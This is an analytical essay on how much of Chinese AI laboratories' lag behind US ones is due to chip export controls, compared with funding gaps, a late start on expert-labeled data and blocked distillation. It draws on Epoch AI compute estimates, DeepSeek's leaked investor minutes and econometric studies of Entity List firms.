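One way to attribute the lag is to calculate how much of it the compute shortage should cause. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, nearly 16 times as many. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, as estimated earlier, and leaders also use four times as much compute each year, effective compute at the frontier grows 24-fold a year. At that rate, a 16-fold shortage should cause a lag of about ten months. If methods improved fourfold or twentyfold a year instead,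 the lag would be 12 or 7.5 months.

Kimi K2 Thinking appeared in November 2025 with a score slightly below the one OpenAI's o3 had reached in April, so the actual lag was about seven months. On these numbers, the shortage of compute was enough to cause the whole lag and up to five months more, which leaves no delay to attribute to a second lever. Moonshot must have made up the extra months, perhaps through its own methods, published research or distillation.

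The calculation is rough, and Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. xAI's Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5 despite using more than seven times as much compute, by equally speculative estimates, so comparing one pair of models can mislead badly.

Lack of money also contributes to the compute shortage, so chip controls don't explain all of it. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so they would have bought fewer chips even without controls. Nobody knows the real split, but if Moonshot would have had a quarter of OpenAI's compute without controls, then the controls account for a fourfold shortage and lack of money for the other fourfold. Each would then be responsible for about five of the ten months.

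### Before and after the H20 and H200 decisions

Analysts can compare progress before and after April 2025, when Nvidia's H20 became subject to a license requirement. The requirement changed where China got its chips. Official Nvidia exports paused, and Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

Any effect on Chinese models is harder to see. If losing the H20 had quickly slowed the leading laboratories, their lag should have grown over the next year or so. Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July 2026, less than the average lag since 2023. This is decent evidence that cutting off one chip does not set the best Chinese laboratory back within 15 months, but poor evidence about chip controls in general, because laboratories could use chips they already had, smuggle them in or rent them abroad.

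A before-and-after comparison can lead researchers to blame the wrong government for a delay. Three anonymous sources told Reuters that DeepSeek postponed its R2 model after struggling to train it on Huawei chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025). They also said DeepSeek had been encouraged to use those chips instead of Nvidia's. The US controls made good chips scarce, but China's push for domestic ones may have caused this delay.

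The easing of H200 controls in January 2026 should in principle work as the reverse experiment. CFR estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. But chips are not necessarily delivered when the policy changes, so a proper test requires data on how many licensed chips arrived, when and at which companies. Without that data, researchers could not tell whether a laboratory's improvement in 2026 came from licensed H200s, new Huawei chips or smuggled Nvidia ones.

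### What Chinese developers say, and to whom

Minutes of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors leaked in July 2026. Zhang (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that Liang traced every difference in talent, models and applications to computing power. According to the minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had about a twentieth of their compute.

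Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek paused a new funding round partly because online accounts of the meeting had frustrated Liang. That reaction suggests that at least some of the leak was accurate.

Liang was raising money, so he had a motive to blame compute, which money can buy, rather than weak researchers or bad ideas, which would discourage investors. In its V4 paper, Liang's company had said it was three to six months behind. It may have been comparing itself with different American models in the two statements, but it was also addressing potential customers in the paper and investors when raising money.

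Some of the remarks are more believable because they didn't help Liang's case. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said that competitors needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". This admission implies that the controls restrict DeepSeek less than its legal purchases would suggest.

Other remarks by Liang count against explaining the lag by chips alone. He said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model with 800 billion active weights, the size of the largest current ones, even if it spent all its new funding on compute. It therefore lacked money as well as permission to buy chips. In the translation by The Low Down (2026), Liang also described a gap in expert-labeled training data. He said that American companies had started earlier and that DeepSeek was already expanding this work as fast as it could, with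 half of its core researchers on labeling. Neither money nor chips limited the pace. If this is right, part of the lag comes from a late start, which export controls did not cause.

DeepSeek acknowledged in its V3.2 report that it had trained with less compute than its rivals. This is better evidence than the leaked minutes, because the company published it even though it made the product look worse. It still doesn't explain why compute was short.

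### What econometric studies measure

Economists can learn more from comparing companies than countries, because the US government has put some Chinese firms on the Entity List and left similar ones off. A difference-in-differences study compares how the two groups changed. If research spending rose from 100 to 130 at listed firms and from 100 to 140 at unlisted ones, the estimated effect of listing is a reduction of 10 in spending.

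*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) matched firms listed under sanctions with unlisted firms, using data from 2015 to 2022. Listing did not increase firms' research spending or research intensity. This counts against the popular claim that sanctions spur Chinese companies to invest more in research, but the data end just as the main chip controls begin.

Later work looks at other outcomes. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used a large database of company accounts to study the financial performance of targeted firms, and noted how little evidence existed on the subject. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 listed chip companies, sorting them by what their executives had told investors about the controls. The CSIS study can help show what the controls cost sellers, but not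 how much they slowed Chinese AI.

Comparing listed and unlisted Chinese companies can reveal the effect of being on the list, but not the effect of the chip rule itself, because both have needed a license for an H100 since October 2022.

### Who gets the credit

There is strong evidence that chip controls have limited China's computing power. Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace those Nvidia would otherwise sell there, and smugglers would not take such trouble over chips that buyers could easily get legally. The evidence that this slowed Chinese models is weaker but still fairly good, since compute matters to capability and DeepSeek has said publicly that it was short of compute.

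The length of the delay is uncertain, but it has a rough upper limit. If China would at best have tied with the United States without any controls, the controls cannot have delayed it by more than its current lag. Measured by the abilities of released models, that lag is about five to eight months as of mid-2026, and some of it is due to lack of money and a late start on data. The limit would be higher if China were compared with American laboratories' unreleased models.

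Chip controls probably account for most of whatever delay US policy caused, because little else was in force. The control on model weights went unenforced, and the June 2026 letter was short-lived. The ban on Americans supporting Chinese chipmakers may well have helped, but it worked by making chips scarcer. American companies' blocking of distillation may have slowed Chinese laboratories somewhat in 2026, but no published figures show by how much. The problem of dividing credit between interacting levers will matter more if governments add a serious second one.

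### Data that would separate the levers

Reports of training compute would help most if they covered experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as the final run, and listed which chips a developer used and where. Chinese companies have no reason to report honestly to Washington, but overseas data centers that serve them must already identify their users under the November 2026 rule. BIS could also ask the operators of these data centers how many chip-hours each Chinese customer used, and auditors could check a sample against power bills and billing records. Public sources are a poor substitute. The database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10 to 20 percent of China's computing performance, and its compilers suspect that Chinese owners have become more secretive.

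Rules that start at different times or places would provide the comparison group that China as a whole lacks. The November rule accidentally created one, because researchers can compare server shipments to China from the five countries it singled out with shipments from countries whose rules didn't change. Smugglers may reroute shipments through other countries, which would make the rule look more effective than it was, so the study should also check whether total arrivals in China fell. The rule's grace period for existing rentals allows another comparison. If officials record which Chinese laboratories lose capacity first, they can see whether those laboratories slow down before the others.

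The same approach could isolate the effect of distillation. American companies cut off Chinese developers at different times. If the companies told CAISI whom they had blocked and when, CAISI could test whether those developers' next models fell behind on private benchmarks, compared with models from developers that still had access. All of these developers face the same chip controls, so chips would not explain a difference. But China has perhaps half a dozen leading laboratories, so only a large effect would be distinguishable from chance.
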